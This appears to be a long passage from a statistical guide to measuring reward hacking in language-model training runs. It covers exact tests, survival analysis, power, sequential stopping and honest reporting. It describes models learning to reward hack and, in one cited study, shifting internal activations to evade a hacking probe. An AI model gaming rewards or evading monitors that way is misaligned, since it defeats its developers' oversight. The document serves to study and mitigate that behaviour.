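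Restarting the learning rate schedule would help show whether the clean runs are immune or were protected only by the schedule. Immune runs would stay clean. Otherwise, each run would have a 53% chance of hacking during another full cycle, and four runs would all stay clean only 5% of the time. Restarting the clean runs and recording the new schedule would be more informative than letting them continue at a learning rate near zero.

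Even a run that still does not hack after a restart may do so under a different recipe. Harder problems caused every unprotected run in Wong and colleagues' experiments to hack, and the recipe changes that Deng and colleagues tested could substantially change when hacking began. A higher sampling temperature might also bring back a hack that the model had stopped producing. A developer with four clean runs out of ten should therefore report that 40% were clean at a stated step under a stated schedule, and should not describe them as runs that never hack.

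## Testing whether a mitigation reduced hacking

A mitigation is any change to a training recipe meant to prevent hacking, such as a penalty or an easier set of problems. To test one, a developer trains some runs with it and some without, then compares how many hacked in each group. With only a few runs per group, even a large difference can arise by chance.

### Fisher's exact test

The counts form a two-by-two table, whose row and column totals statisticians call the margins.

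| | Hacked | Clean | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without mitigation | a | n₁ − a | n₁ |
| With mitigation | b | n₂ − b | n₂ |
| Total | s | N − s | N |

Suppose the mitigation has no effect, so that both recipes have the same p. The chance of this table is the product of two binomial probabilities, and the chance of s hacked runs in total is a third one. Dividing the product by the third gives the chance of the table for a known total, and p cancels out:

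P(a | s) = C(n₁, a) × C(n₂, b) / C(N, s).

Fisher's exact test adds up these chances for every table that has the same row and column totals and is at least as extreme as the observed one. The sum is the p-value, the chance of a difference at least this large if the mitigation has no effect.

With three runs per condition, the clearest possible result is that all three unprotected runs hack and none of the mitigated runs do. There are C(6, 3) = 20 ways to choose which three of the six runs hack, and only one of them is this result. Counting the opposite result as equally extreme doubles 1/20 to a two-sided p-value of 0.10. Three runs per condition therefore can't reach the usual 5% level with this test, however well the mitigation works. With four runs per condition, the clearest result has a p-value of 2/70, or about 0.03.

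### Barnard's and Boschloo's tests

Fisher's test considers only tables with the observed total, although nobody decided beforehand how many runs would hack. Barnard proposed in 1945 to consider every table that the two groups could have produced. His test works in three steps:

1. Rank all possible tables by how strongly they suggest a difference.
2. For a given common p, add up the chances of all tables ranked at least as high as the observed one.
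3. Repeat this for every p from 0 to 1 and take the largest sum as the p-value.

Taking the largest sum keeps the test valid for every possible value of p. With three runs in each group, the chance that all the runs without the mitigation hack and none of the runs with it do is p³(1 − p)³, which is at most 1/64. Boschloo's test uses the same steps but ranks the tables by their Fisher p-values.

| Runs per condition | Smallest two-sided p-value, Fisher | Same, Barnard or Boschloo |
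|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.10 | 0.03 |
| 4 | 0.03 | 0.008 |
| 5 | 0.008 | 0.002 |

Unconditional exact tests such as Boschloo's have more power than Fisher's test, meaning a better chance of detecting a real effect. Mehta and Senchaudhuri (2003), in *Conditional versus Unconditional Exact Tests for Comparing Two Binomials*, attribute the difference to how few p-values Fisher's test can produce. It treats the total number of runs that hacked as fixed, which leaves only a few possible tables. Its p-value therefore moves in large jumps, and the largest value that counts as significant at the 5% level is usually well below 5%. With ten runs per condition and a true hacking rate of 50% in both, a two-sided Fisher test at the 5% level wrongly finds a difference only 1.3% of the time. Boschloo's test does so 4.2% of the time, still within the limit.

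Mehta and Senchaudhuri illustrate this with a vaccine trial in which 7 of 15 vaccinated people and 12 of 15 unvaccinated people caught influenza. The one-sided p-value is 0.064 by Fisher's test and 0.034 by Barnard's. Barnard's test loses some power by searching for the worst p-value, but in two-by-two tables the finer steps between its possible p-values more than offset that loss. Fay and Hunsberger (2017), in *Practical Valid Inferences for the Two-Sample Binomial Problem*, add that Boschloo's test is never less powerful than Fisher's.

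Because of the jumps, adding observations can also reduce a test's power. In one of Fay and Hunsberger's examples, the true rates are 80% in one group and 1% in the other. A one-sided Fisher test at the 2.5% level detects the difference 72% of the time with five observations per group, but only 63% of the time with six. Adding an observation can also have odd effects in tests that let the total vary. One such test gives a p-value of 0.0496 for five of nine against seven of seven. An eighth observation in the second group raises the p-value whatever its result, to 0.051 or 0.172.

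### The objection to letting the total vary

Yates (1984), in *Tests of Significance for 2 × 2 Contingency Tables*, defends Fisher's test. Barnard's 1/64 is the product of 20/64, the chance that exactly three of six runs hack when p is 0.5, and 1/20, the chance that those three are all unprotected. In his view, the total number of hacking runs indicates how precise the comparison is, but not whether the groups differ, so the 20/64 should not make the evidence look stronger.

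Yates illustrates this with a bet. Two groups of five runs both have p = 0.5, and the bettor wins if the first group has at least three more hacked runs than the second. The chance of winning is 5.5%. If the bettor learns that five runs hacked in total, the chance rises to 10.3%. It falls to 2.4% if the total is six, and to zero if it is eight. Yates thinks an analyst should use the total, as a sensible bettor would. Barnard himself came round to this view in 1949.

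Many later statisticians objected to treating the total number of runs that hacked as fixed, as Fisher's exact test does. Lydersen, Fagerland and Laake write in *Recommended tests for association in 2×2 tables* that the traditional version of the test "should practically never be used" (quoted in *Against the systematic use of Fisher's exact test*, 2010). They recommend tests that let the total vary, or a mid-p version of Fisher's test, which gives similar results.

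Part of this dispute is about what a p-value is for. Yates objects to fixed thresholds such as 5% and wants the p-value to describe the evidence in a single table. But a developer who will adopt every mitigation that passes a threshold needs to limit how often ineffective ones pass. Boschloo's test provides that limit and is less conservative than Fisher's exact test. It suits training runs because, with fresh seeds, the total number of runs that hack isn't fixed in advance. The developer should choose the test before seeing the counts, since the choice can determine whether a mitigation passes.

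### Hard and easy problems

Wong and colleagues trained ten runs on each of their easy, medium and hard problem sets. The starting model had a 38% success rate on the medium set. Without a monitor, all ten runs on the hard set hacked, as did six of the ten on the easy set.

Sixteen of the 20 runs hacked, so four were clean. If difficulty made no difference, the chance that all four would come from the easy set is

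C(10, 4) / C(20, 4) = 210 / 4,845 = 0.043,

and the two-sided Fisher p-value is 0.09. Barnard's and Boschloo's tests both give 0.04, and the mid-p version also gives 0.04. The same data thus miss the 5% level by one respectable method and reach it by three others. The counts are moderate evidence that easier problems reduce hacking within 400 steps.

The result for the screening countermeasure is clearer. After an early success, screening failed to prevent hacking in four of ten runs, whereas all ten unprotected runs on the same hard problems hacked. The p-value is 0.01 with Fisher's test and 0.004 with Boschloo's. Screening very probably reduced hacking, but a mitigation that still lets 40% of runs hack may be of little use.

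### How large the difference could be

A p-value of 0.09 doesn't mean that problem difficulty has no effect. An interval for the difference between the two values of p shows which effects remain possible. Fay and Hunsberger describe the melded interval, which combines the beta distributions behind the Clopper-Pearson limits. For k hacked runs out of n, let

W_low ~ Beta(k, n − k + 1), W_high ~ Beta(k + 1, n − k).

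The lower limit for the difference is the 2.5th percentile of W_low for the first recipe minus W_high for the second. The upper limit is the 97.5th percentile of W_high for the first minus W_low for the second. If k = 0, W_low is exactly 0, and if k = n, W_high is exactly 1. The interval excludes zero when the one-sided Fisher p-value is below 2.5%, so the test and the interval agree. Extensive calculations support the interval's coverage, but Fay and Hunsberger note that there is still no rigorous proof. The R package in *Exact Tests and Confidence Intervals for 2x2 Tables* computes both the interval and Boschloo's test.

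A Bayesian analysis gives the probability that the second recipe has the lower p. The table uses a separate uniform prior for each recipe.

| Hacked runs | Difference in p (points) | Melded 95% interval | Probability that the second p is lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard 10 of 10, easy 6 of 10 | 40 | −4 to 74 | 98% |
| No mitigation 10 of 10, screening 4 of 10 | 60 | 11 to 88 | 99.8% |
| 3 of 3, 0 of 3 | 100 | −11 to 100 | 99% |
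| 0 of 3, 0 of 3 | 0 | −71 to 71 | 50% |

The last row is the most likely to mislead, because two recipes with three clean runs each look identical even though one could lead to hacking far more often than the other.

The Bayesian estimate of the difference between the hard and easy problems is 33 points, with a 95% credible interval of 3 to 64. There is an 80% chance that the difference exceeds 20 points. On this evidence, a developer would probably choose the easy set, even though Fisher's test is not significant. These figures depend on the separate uniform priors, which assume that the result for one recipe carries no information about the other.

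### The 70-step delay

Wong and colleagues found an average delay of 70 steps on the easy set, with a p-value below 0.001. The p-value for the counts, 0.09, can be much higher because it tests a different outcome and may come from different runs.

The paper's text doesn't specify which runs the average covers. The accompanying plots include unmonitored runs and runs with one of two kinds of monitor, so the comparison could use ten runs per set or as many as 30. This affects how strong the evidence is for unmonitored training. If the test was a t-test on the 16 unmonitored runs that hacked, a p-value below 0.001 would require the standard deviation of onsets within each set to be no more than about 33 steps. With 30 onsets per set, it could be up to 78 steps. A pooled result would also average over three training methods, and if the share of monitored runs differed between the two sets, it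 would need to compare runs trained the same way.

The paper also doesn't say how the average treats runs that never hacked. It probably excludes them, at least if it covers only unmonitored runs. Suppose the four clean runs had counted as starting at step 400. For the easy set to average only 70 steps later than the hard set, the six easy runs that hacked would have to start earlier on average than the hard runs, unless the hard runs averaged more than 225 steps. Earlier runs in this environment usually started hacking after 80 to 100 steps.

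Leaving clean runs out of the average onset can bias it. Suppose ten unprotected runs start hacking at steps 60, 70, 80, 85, 90, 95, 100, 110, 120 and 140, an average of 95. A mitigation that completely protects the four earliest runs and doesn't affect the others would raise the average to 109 without delaying any run. If it protected the four latest runs instead, the average would fall to 80, and the mitigation would appear to speed up hacking. With onsets like these, selection could explain at most 14 of the 70 steps, so a real delay is likely, but the average does not measure it exactly.

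### The log-rank test

The log-rank test compares onset times between the two groups and includes the runs that stayed clean. At each onset, it calculates the expected number of hacks in each group if both had the same hazard. If 9 of the 19 runs still clean are unprotected, the next onset adds 9/19 to the unprotected group's expected total. The test then compares each group's expected total with its observed total.

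We can see what onset times add by comparing the ten invented hard runs above with ten invented easy runs, six that started hacking at steps 125, 135, 150, 165, 185 and 230 and four that were still clean at step 400. These data match the published counts and the 70-step difference. If the two groups had equal hazards, we would expect 3.5 hacks in the hard runs and 12.5 in the easy runs, but there were ten and six.

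Most software turns this difference into a p-value with a large-sample approximation. With few runs, it is better to use permutations:

1. Order all the runs by onset, ignoring which group they belong to.
2. Give each run a score. A run that hacks gets 1 minus the sum of 1/(runs at risk) over all onsets up to and including its own. A clean run gets 0 minus the same sum up to its last step.
3. Add up the scores of the unprotected runs. The total equals observed minus expected hacks, here 6.5.
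4. Reassign the group labels in every possible way and count how often the total is at least as far from zero.

In the example, the first run to hack scores 1 − 1/20 = 0.95, the second 0.90, and each clean run −1.51. There are 184,756 ways to pick ten of the 20 runs, and only eight give a total score at least as extreme as 6.5 in either direction, so the p-value is 0.00004. Fisher's test on the same runs gives 0.09 because it uses only the fact that four easy runs were clean, while the log-rank test also uses the fact that nearly all the hard runs hacked before any easy run did.

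Using onset times doesn't make up for having too few runs. With three runs per condition, there are still only 20 ways to assign runs to conditions, so the smallest possible two-sided p-value remains 0.10. If the two groups were perfectly separated, software that uses the approximation would report 0.025, which overstates the evidence. The permutation version also requires the developer to observe both groups for equally long. If the mitigated runs stopped at step 200 and the others at step 400, swapping their labels would not be a fair comparison.

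### When the curves cross

The log-rank test adds up differences over all of training, so an early advantage can cancel a later disadvantage. Suppose five of ten runs without a mitigation hack at steps 50, 60, 70, 80 and 90, and the rest do not hack before step 400. With the mitigation, no run hacks before step 220, but seven hack between steps 220 and 340.

| | Without mitigation | With mitigation |
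|---|---|---|
| Hacked by step 200 | 5 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Hacked by step 400 | 5 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| Average clean steps, up to 400 | 235 | 316 |

The unprotected group had five hacks, close to the 5.2 expected if both groups had equal hazards. The log-rank test therefore gives a p-value of about 0.9, even though the two recipes behave very differently. At step 200, Fisher's test gives a p-value of 0.03 in favour of the mitigation.

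This mitigation is worth using for a 200-step run but not for a 400-step run. The main test should therefore compare p with and without the mitigation at a horizon chosen in advance to suit the planned run. The developer should also plot both survival curves before trusting a log-rank result.

### Preventing hacking or delaying it

A lower count of hacked runs at step 400 can mean that a mitigation prevented hacking or only postponed it. In the earlier example, six of ten runs started hacking, at steps 80, 95, 110, 150, 210 and 320, and four stayed clean. If a mitigation delayed every onset by 200 steps, only four runs would have hacked by step 400, but all six would have hacked by step 520. If it delayed every onset by 350 steps, all ten runs would be clean at step 400, and the mitigation would appear to have prevented hacking entirely.

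A significant log-rank test does not distinguish delaying hacks from preventing them either, because both make hacks rarer early on. The same change can even do both. If a mitigation halves the hazard at every step, the runs that hack tend to do so later, and a p(400) of 60% falls to 37%. There is then no separate prevention effect to measure, because the lower hazard also explains why more runs reach any given horizon without a hack.

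Training the mitigated runs for longer is the best way to tell the effects apart. If the mitigation only delays hacking by D steps, p for the mitigated runs at step T + D should equal p for the unprotected runs at step T. A developer who trained unprotected runs for 400 steps can test whether a 200-step delay explains the whole reduction by training the mitigated runs for 600 steps and checking whether their p is still lower than the unprotected p at step 400. The learning rate must stay high enough in the extra steps for hacking to spread.

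If the runs on hard problems all started hacking well before step 330, a uniform 70-step delay cannot explain the four clean runs on easy problems. Extending the easy runs to 800 steps barely changed their hack rates, which also suggests more than a short delay. Still, the evidence that easier problems delay hacking is stronger than the evidence that they prevent it, because the evidence for prevention comes from four clean runs.

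### Pairing runs by data order

Data order can affect when hacking starts. Comparing each mitigated run with an unmitigated run that has the same seed removes this source of noise, because both runs see the problems in the same order. Pairing runs by seed makes no sense when comparing the hard and easy sets, because the same seed shuffles different problems.

For yes-or-no results, the paired method is McNemar's test. It ignores pairs in which both runs hacked or neither did. If the mitigation does nothing, each remaining pair is equally likely to favour either side. Suppose that, of 20 pairs, both runs hacked in nine, only the run without the mitigation hacked in six, and neither run hacked in five. All six pairs that differ favour the mitigation, so the p-value is 2/2⁶, or 0.03. Fisher's test ignores the pairing and compares 15 hacked runs out of 20 with nine out of 20, which gives a p-value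 of 0.11.

With fewer runs, pairing can make the test weaker. All ten unprotected runs on the hard problems hacked, so if the screened runs used the same seeds, exactly six pairs differ and the paired p-value is again 0.03, compared with 0.01 for the unpaired test. Because every order led to hacking without screening, the unprotected runs did not show which orders were safer, and pairing removed no noise.

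Pairing is more useful for onset times when nearly all runs hack. If the onsets of paired runs have a correlation of 0.5, pairing halves the variance of the average difference, as much as training twice as many runs would. Data order would have to matter a great deal for the correlation to be that high, because the sampled answers still differ between the two runs.

An exact paired test also has fewer possible outcomes than an unpaired one. Swapping the labels within each of n pairs gives only 2ⁿ assignments, so the smallest two-sided p-value is 0.25 with three pairs, 0.06 with five and 0.03 with six. Five pairs therefore can't reach significance at the 5% level, although four unpaired runs per condition can. A developer with fewer than six pairs should analyse the runs as unpaired, and should decide this before training.

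### Testing many mitigations

If a developer tests ten useless mitigations at the 5% level in independent experiments, the chance of at least one significant result can be as high as 40%. The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of tests. Holm's method gives the same protection against false positives with more power. It compares the smallest of m p-values with 0.05/m, the next with 0.05/(m − 1) and so on, and stops at the first p-value that exceeds its threshold.

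The Benjamini-Hochberg method instead limits the expected share of false findings among the mitigations declared effective, here to 5%. The developer sorts the p-values of the m mitigations tested from smallest to largest, finds the largest rank i whose p-value is at most 0.05 × i/m, and accepts that mitigation and all those ranked before it.

Suppose five mitigations have ten runs each, and all ten unprotected runs hacked.

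| Hacked runs with mitigation | Fisher p-value | Bonferroni | Holm | Benjamini-Hochberg |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 10 | 0.003 | Accept | Accept | Accept |
| 4 of 10 | 0.011 | Reject | Accept | Accept |
| 5 of 10 | 0.033 | Reject | Reject | Accept |
| 5 of 10 | 0.033 | Reject | Reject | Accept |
| 7 of 10 | 0.21 | Reject | Reject | Reject |

Benjamini-Hochberg suits a search for mitigations worth testing further, where a false lead wastes only a few more runs. Holm's method is better for claiming that a particular mitigation works, because it limits the chance of making even one false claim. Wong and colleagues applied both kinds of correction in a separate analysis of individual answers. Of 70 correlations, 37 had p-values below 0.05, when about 3.5 would be expected by chance. All 37 remained significant after Benjamini-Hochberg correction, and 26 remained significant after Bonferroni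 correction.

Comparisons of whole runs rarely produce p-values this small. With five runs per condition, the smallest possible Fisher p-value is 0.0079, so under Bonferroni no mitigation can pass if the developer tests more than six. Sharing one unprotected group between all the comparisons saves runs, but an unusually high number of hacks in that group makes every mitigation look better. Several significant results against the same ten unprotected runs are therefore not independent confirmations. The number of tests must also include mitigations the developer tried and dropped, and any extra horizons or hacking thresholds they tried.

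## How many runs to train, and for how long

A developer can use a computing budget for more runs or for longer ones. Deng and colleagues report an average of 49 A100 hours per run for their four-billion-parameter model, for runs of only about 193 steps. In their Lazy environment, that model's runs lasted 400 steps and took about 74 A100 hours each. At that rate, comparing two recipes with ten runs each takes about 1,500 A100 hours.

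### Dividing a budget of steps

With a constant hazard of 0.0023 per step, 4,000 steps at risk produce about nine onsets on average, whether those steps come from many short runs or a few long ones.

Once a run starts reward hacking, it is no longer at risk of onset, so its later steps add nothing to the estimate of the hazard. If every run continues to its planned end, 4,000 steps give an average of 7.4 onsets when split into 20 runs of 200 steps, 6.0 with ten runs of 400 and 4.2 with five runs of 800. Shorter runs therefore look better, but only if the hazard is constant.

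The balance changes if some runs never hack. Suppose 40% of runs never do, and the other 60% are hackable, with a hazard of 0.01 per step, so nearly all of them start hacking by step 400. The developer wants to estimate the hackable share. If the hazard is known, the standard errors are as follows.

| Design | Total steps | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 runs of 400 steps | 4,000 | 15.8 |
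| 10 runs of 800 steps | 8,000 | 15.5 |
| 20 runs of 400 steps | 8,000 | 11.2 |

Doubling the length of runs from 400 to 800 steps hardly helps, because almost every run that will ever hack has started hacking by step 400. Even infinitely long runs would leave a standard error of 15.5 points. Even if each run is stopped when hacking starts, doubling the length would add an average of 161 steps per run, 160 of them in runs that never hack.

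The horizon should be based on the planned training run. Wong and colleagues chose their run lengths based on when behaviour stopped changing, and used 200 steps instead of 400 for biographies, where hacking began much earlier. Once the horizon is long enough, the rest of the budget should go to more runs. Extending runs past the horizon to check for late hacking uses the same budget, and Wong and colleagues had the budget to do this only for their runs on easy problems.

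### Stopping a run once it hacks

A run has supplied its onset as soon as it meets the criterion, so the developer can stop it there. With a constant hazard h and horizon T, the average length of a run is then

(1 − e^(−hT)) / h.

For h = 0.0023 and T = 400, a run stopped when hacking starts lasts about 260 steps on average, 35% fewer than a full run. If a full run takes 74 hours, stopping saves about 26 hours per run, and a budget of 4,000 steps covers 15 runs instead of ten. The saving is larger for recipes that hack early. If every run starts hacking around step 100, stopping saves three-quarters of the steps. Waiting for five consecutive steps above the threshold to confirm the onset adds only a few steps.

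The developer should still fix the number of runs, n, in advance. If the developer keeps starting new runs until the money runs out, n will depend on how quickly the earlier runs hacked.

A developer who stops a run at onset also doesn't see what the model does next. When Wong and colleagues penalized hacking with a probe, the models first hacked in ways the probe already missed. They shifted their internal activations to evade the probe only after hacking had become dominant, so a developer who stopped at onset would have missed this shift. The same researchers found that models trained on easy problems solved about four percentage points more test problems than models trained on hard ones, even among runs that hacked. That comparison requires finished runs, as does any later check with a stricter threshold. A reasonable compromise is to choose two or three seeds before training and let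 those runs continue to the horizon whatever happens.

### The power to detect a mitigation

An analyst can calculate a test's exact power for two groups of runs by adding up the probabilities, under the assumed values of p, of all the pairs of counts that would give a significant result.

With five runs per condition, a two-sided Fisher test at the 5% level finds a reduction in only three cases: five hacked runs against none, five against one, and four against none. If the mitigation lowers p from 80% to 40%, those results have a combined probability of

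0.328 × 0.337 + 0.410 × 0.078 = 14%.

The first product covers the case where five runs hack without the mitigation and at most one hacks with it. The second covers four hacked runs without the mitigation and none with it. The table gives the power for larger experiments and for a fall from 100% to 60%.

| Runs per condition | 80% to 40%, Fisher | 80% to 40%, Boschloo | 100% to 60%, Fisher | 100% to 60%, Boschloo |
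|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 14% | 14% | 9% | 9% |
| 10 | 25% | 42% | 37% | 62% |
| 20 | 65% | 73% | 95% | 95% |
| 30 | 85% | 90% | 99% | Over 99% |

Researchers usually aim for a power of 80%. Five runs per condition give far less than that, and ten are still too few even when every unprotected run hacks. With ten runs, switching from Fisher's test to Boschloo's raises the power from 25% to 42% without using more compute.

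Significant results from small experiments also exaggerate the effect. With five runs per group, only three possible outcomes are significant, and all three show a difference of at least 80 percentage points. If the true reduction is 40 points, any of them would overstate it at least twofold.

A normal approximation gives a quick estimate of the number of runs per condition:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)².

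For a fall from 80% to 40%, the formula gives 20 runs per condition, which is too few according to the exact table. It is more useful for showing how quickly the number of runs needed grows as the difference shrinks. A fall from 80% to 60% would need about 80 runs per condition, or nearly 12,000 A100 hours for both conditions at 74 hours per run. *What Broke & Why* (2026) applies the same kind of formula to test scores with a standard deviation of five points between seeds. Detecting a gain of five points takes 16 seeds per condition, a gain of three takes 44, and a gain of two takes 99.

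Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2018), in *How Many Random Seeds?*, applied such calculations of the required number of runs to reinforcement learning and warned that they can mislead when the statistical test's assumptions don't hold. Few researchers have trained that many runs. Mathieu, Della Vecchia and colleagues (2023), in *AdaStop*, surveyed 18 papers from a 2022 machine learning conference that trained agents on simulated robots, and found that 11 used three to five runs and only three used more than ten.

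*Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (2017) reports ten training runs of one configuration, each with a different seed, split into two groups of five. A t-test comparing the groups across the whole of training gave a p-value of 0.0016, although they differed only by chance.

### Adding runs until the result looks significant

Suppose a developer trains five runs per condition, finds no significant difference, and trains five more of each. Testing twice raises the chance of a false positive, because either test could produce one. A false positive on the first test would have ended the experiment before more runs could correct it.

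The table shows how often this happens if the mitigation does nothing and p is 50% in both conditions. Each look uses the usual 5% threshold.

| Test | Significant after 5 | Significant after 10 | Significant at either look |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fisher | 2.1% | 1.3% | 3.0% |
| Boschloo | 2.1% | 4.2% | 5.5% |
| Chi-squared, uncorrected | 6.1% | 4.2% | 8.7% |

The second look pushes the error rate of Boschloo's test above 5%. The chi-squared test, a large-sample approximation, already exceeds 5% after five runs, and its error rate with two looks is about twice that of a single look after ten. Fisher's test stays below 5% here only because it is so conservative in small samples. *Generic E-Variables for Exact Sequential k-Sample Tests that allow for Optional Stopping* (Turner, Ly and Grünwald, 2021) shows in simulations that Fisher's test also loses its error guarantee when researchers keep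 checking. The paper cites a survey in which more than 55% of psychologists admitted adding data until the results looked good.

Stopping early can be the right decision. Turner and colleagues discuss a Swedish trial of when to induce labour, which ended early after six stillbirths in one group of about 1,380 women and none in the other. Fisher's test gives a p-value of 0.015, but that value is valid only if the researchers had planned those group sizes, so they needed a method that accounted for stopping early.

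### Planned looks

The simplest valid method is to decide in advance when to test the results and divide the 5% threshold between the tests. With tests after five and ten runs, each would use a threshold of 2.5%.

AdaStop, from Mathieu and colleagues, is a more elaborate method. In their example, it trains five runs of each agent, tests for a difference by shuffling the agent labels, and then either stops or trains five more of each, up to a preset maximum. It adjusts for the repeated tests and the number of agents. Five runs of each agent were enough in one comparison of two agents, but another reached the maximum of 30 without finding a difference.

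For small samples, AdaStop's guarantee applies to testing whether two sets of scores have the same distribution, not whether they have the same average. The two questions are equivalent when each run is scored only as hacked or clean, because the probability of hacking, p, determines both the average and the whole distribution.

### Tests that allow a look after every run

The sequential probability ratio test, which goes back to Abraham Wald in the 1940s, keeps a running comparison of two hypotheses. Suppose a developer wants to know whether a recipe has a p of 0.6 or 0.2. The ratio starts at 1 and changes after each run:

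- a clean run multiplies it by 0.8/0.4 = 2;
- a hacked run multiplies it by 0.2/0.6 = 1/3.

The developer concludes that p is 0.2 if the ratio reaches 20, and that p is 0.6 if the ratio falls to 1/20. Five clean runs in a row are enough for the first conclusion, and three hacked runs in a row are enough for the second. If p is 0.6, the ratio has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20, by Ville's inequality. By the same argument, the developer has at most a 5% chance of concluding that p is 0.6 when it is 0.2.

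This test takes an average of about nine runs if p is 0.2 and eight if it is 0.6. A design with a fixed number of runs needs 17 for the same limits on both error rates. But the developer must wait for results before starting more runs, and the experiment has no fixed end. If p is 0.4, the ratio barely drifts, so the test can go on for a long time.

Turner and colleagues provide a similar test for comparing two recipes. The developer trains runs in pairs, one without the mitigation and one with it, and names the values of p that each might have, such as 0.8 without it and 0.4 with it. For each run, the developer divides the probability of the outcome under that run's value by its probability under the average of the two values, 0.6. The developer then multiplies the two results to get the factor for the pair.

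| Without mitigation | With mitigation | Factor |
|---|---|---|
| Hacked | Clean | 2.00 |
| Hacked | Hacked | 0.89 |
| Clean | Clean | 0.75 |
| Clean | Hacked | 0.33 |

If the mitigation does nothing, the product has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20, whatever the common p is, so the developer can stop after any pair. A wrong guess about the two values makes the test slower but not invalid. Five pairs can be enough to reach 20, but the average is at least 17 if the guess is exactly right. In Turner and colleagues' simulations, a version that assumes no particular values needed about as many observations on average as Fisher's test with a fixed sample.

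### Confidence sequences and Bayesian rules

A confidence sequence gives an interval after every run, with coverage that holds whenever the developer stops. That is how *Post-selection inference for e-value based confidence intervals* (2022) defines it. A simple version for one recipe keeps every p for which

p^k × (1 − p)^(n − k) > 1 / (20 × (n + 1) × C(n, k)).

After five clean runs, the anytime-valid 95% interval extends to 0.62, compared with 0.52 for the Clopper-Pearson interval. For six hacked runs out of ten, it is 0.19 to 0.92, compared with 0.26 to 0.88. It is wider because it must remain valid no matter when one stops adding runs. *Exact Anytime-valid Confidence Intervals for Contingency Tables and Beyond* (Turner, 2022) extends the approach to differences and ratios between two groups.

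A Bayesian developer might instead adopt a mitigation as soon as the posterior probability that it lowers p reaches 95%. The posterior doesn't depend on why the developer stopped. If the prior is right, at least 95% of the mitigations adopted this way will lower p. But the rule doesn't limit how often the developer adopts a useless mitigation. If p is 50% with and without the mitigation, a developer with uniform priors who checks after five and ten runs would adopt it 8.9% of the time, compared with 5.8% for one who checks only after ten. Anyone using such a rule should report this error rate. Replacing the posterior with a Bayes factor, a ratio of average likelihoods, doesn't automatically solve the problem. Turner and colleagues show that a standard family of Bayes factors for two proportions lacks the guarantee that their own test provides.

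### What to report

Leaving out runs can change a result more than any choice of test. *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* notes that researchers fairly often reported only the best of several runs. If six of ten runs hacked and a developer reported the five cleanest, readers would see one hacked run in five. A report should state:

- **the criterion** for hacking, as the developer fixed it before training;
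- **the horizon**, with the learning rate schedule;
- **the plan**, including the intended number of runs, the rule for stopping and every look at the results;
- **every run started**, with its seed, including runs that crashed and runs that the developer restarted;
- **the counts** of hacked, clean, degenerate and lost runs in each condition;
- **the onset step** of every hacked run;
- **the last observed step** of every censored run, and why observation ended there.

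A report of the ten invented runs in the survival analysis could read: "We planned and started ten runs of 400 steps, and none crashed. Six began hacking, at steps 80, 95, 110, 150, 210 and 320, and four had not begun hacking when training ended at step 400."
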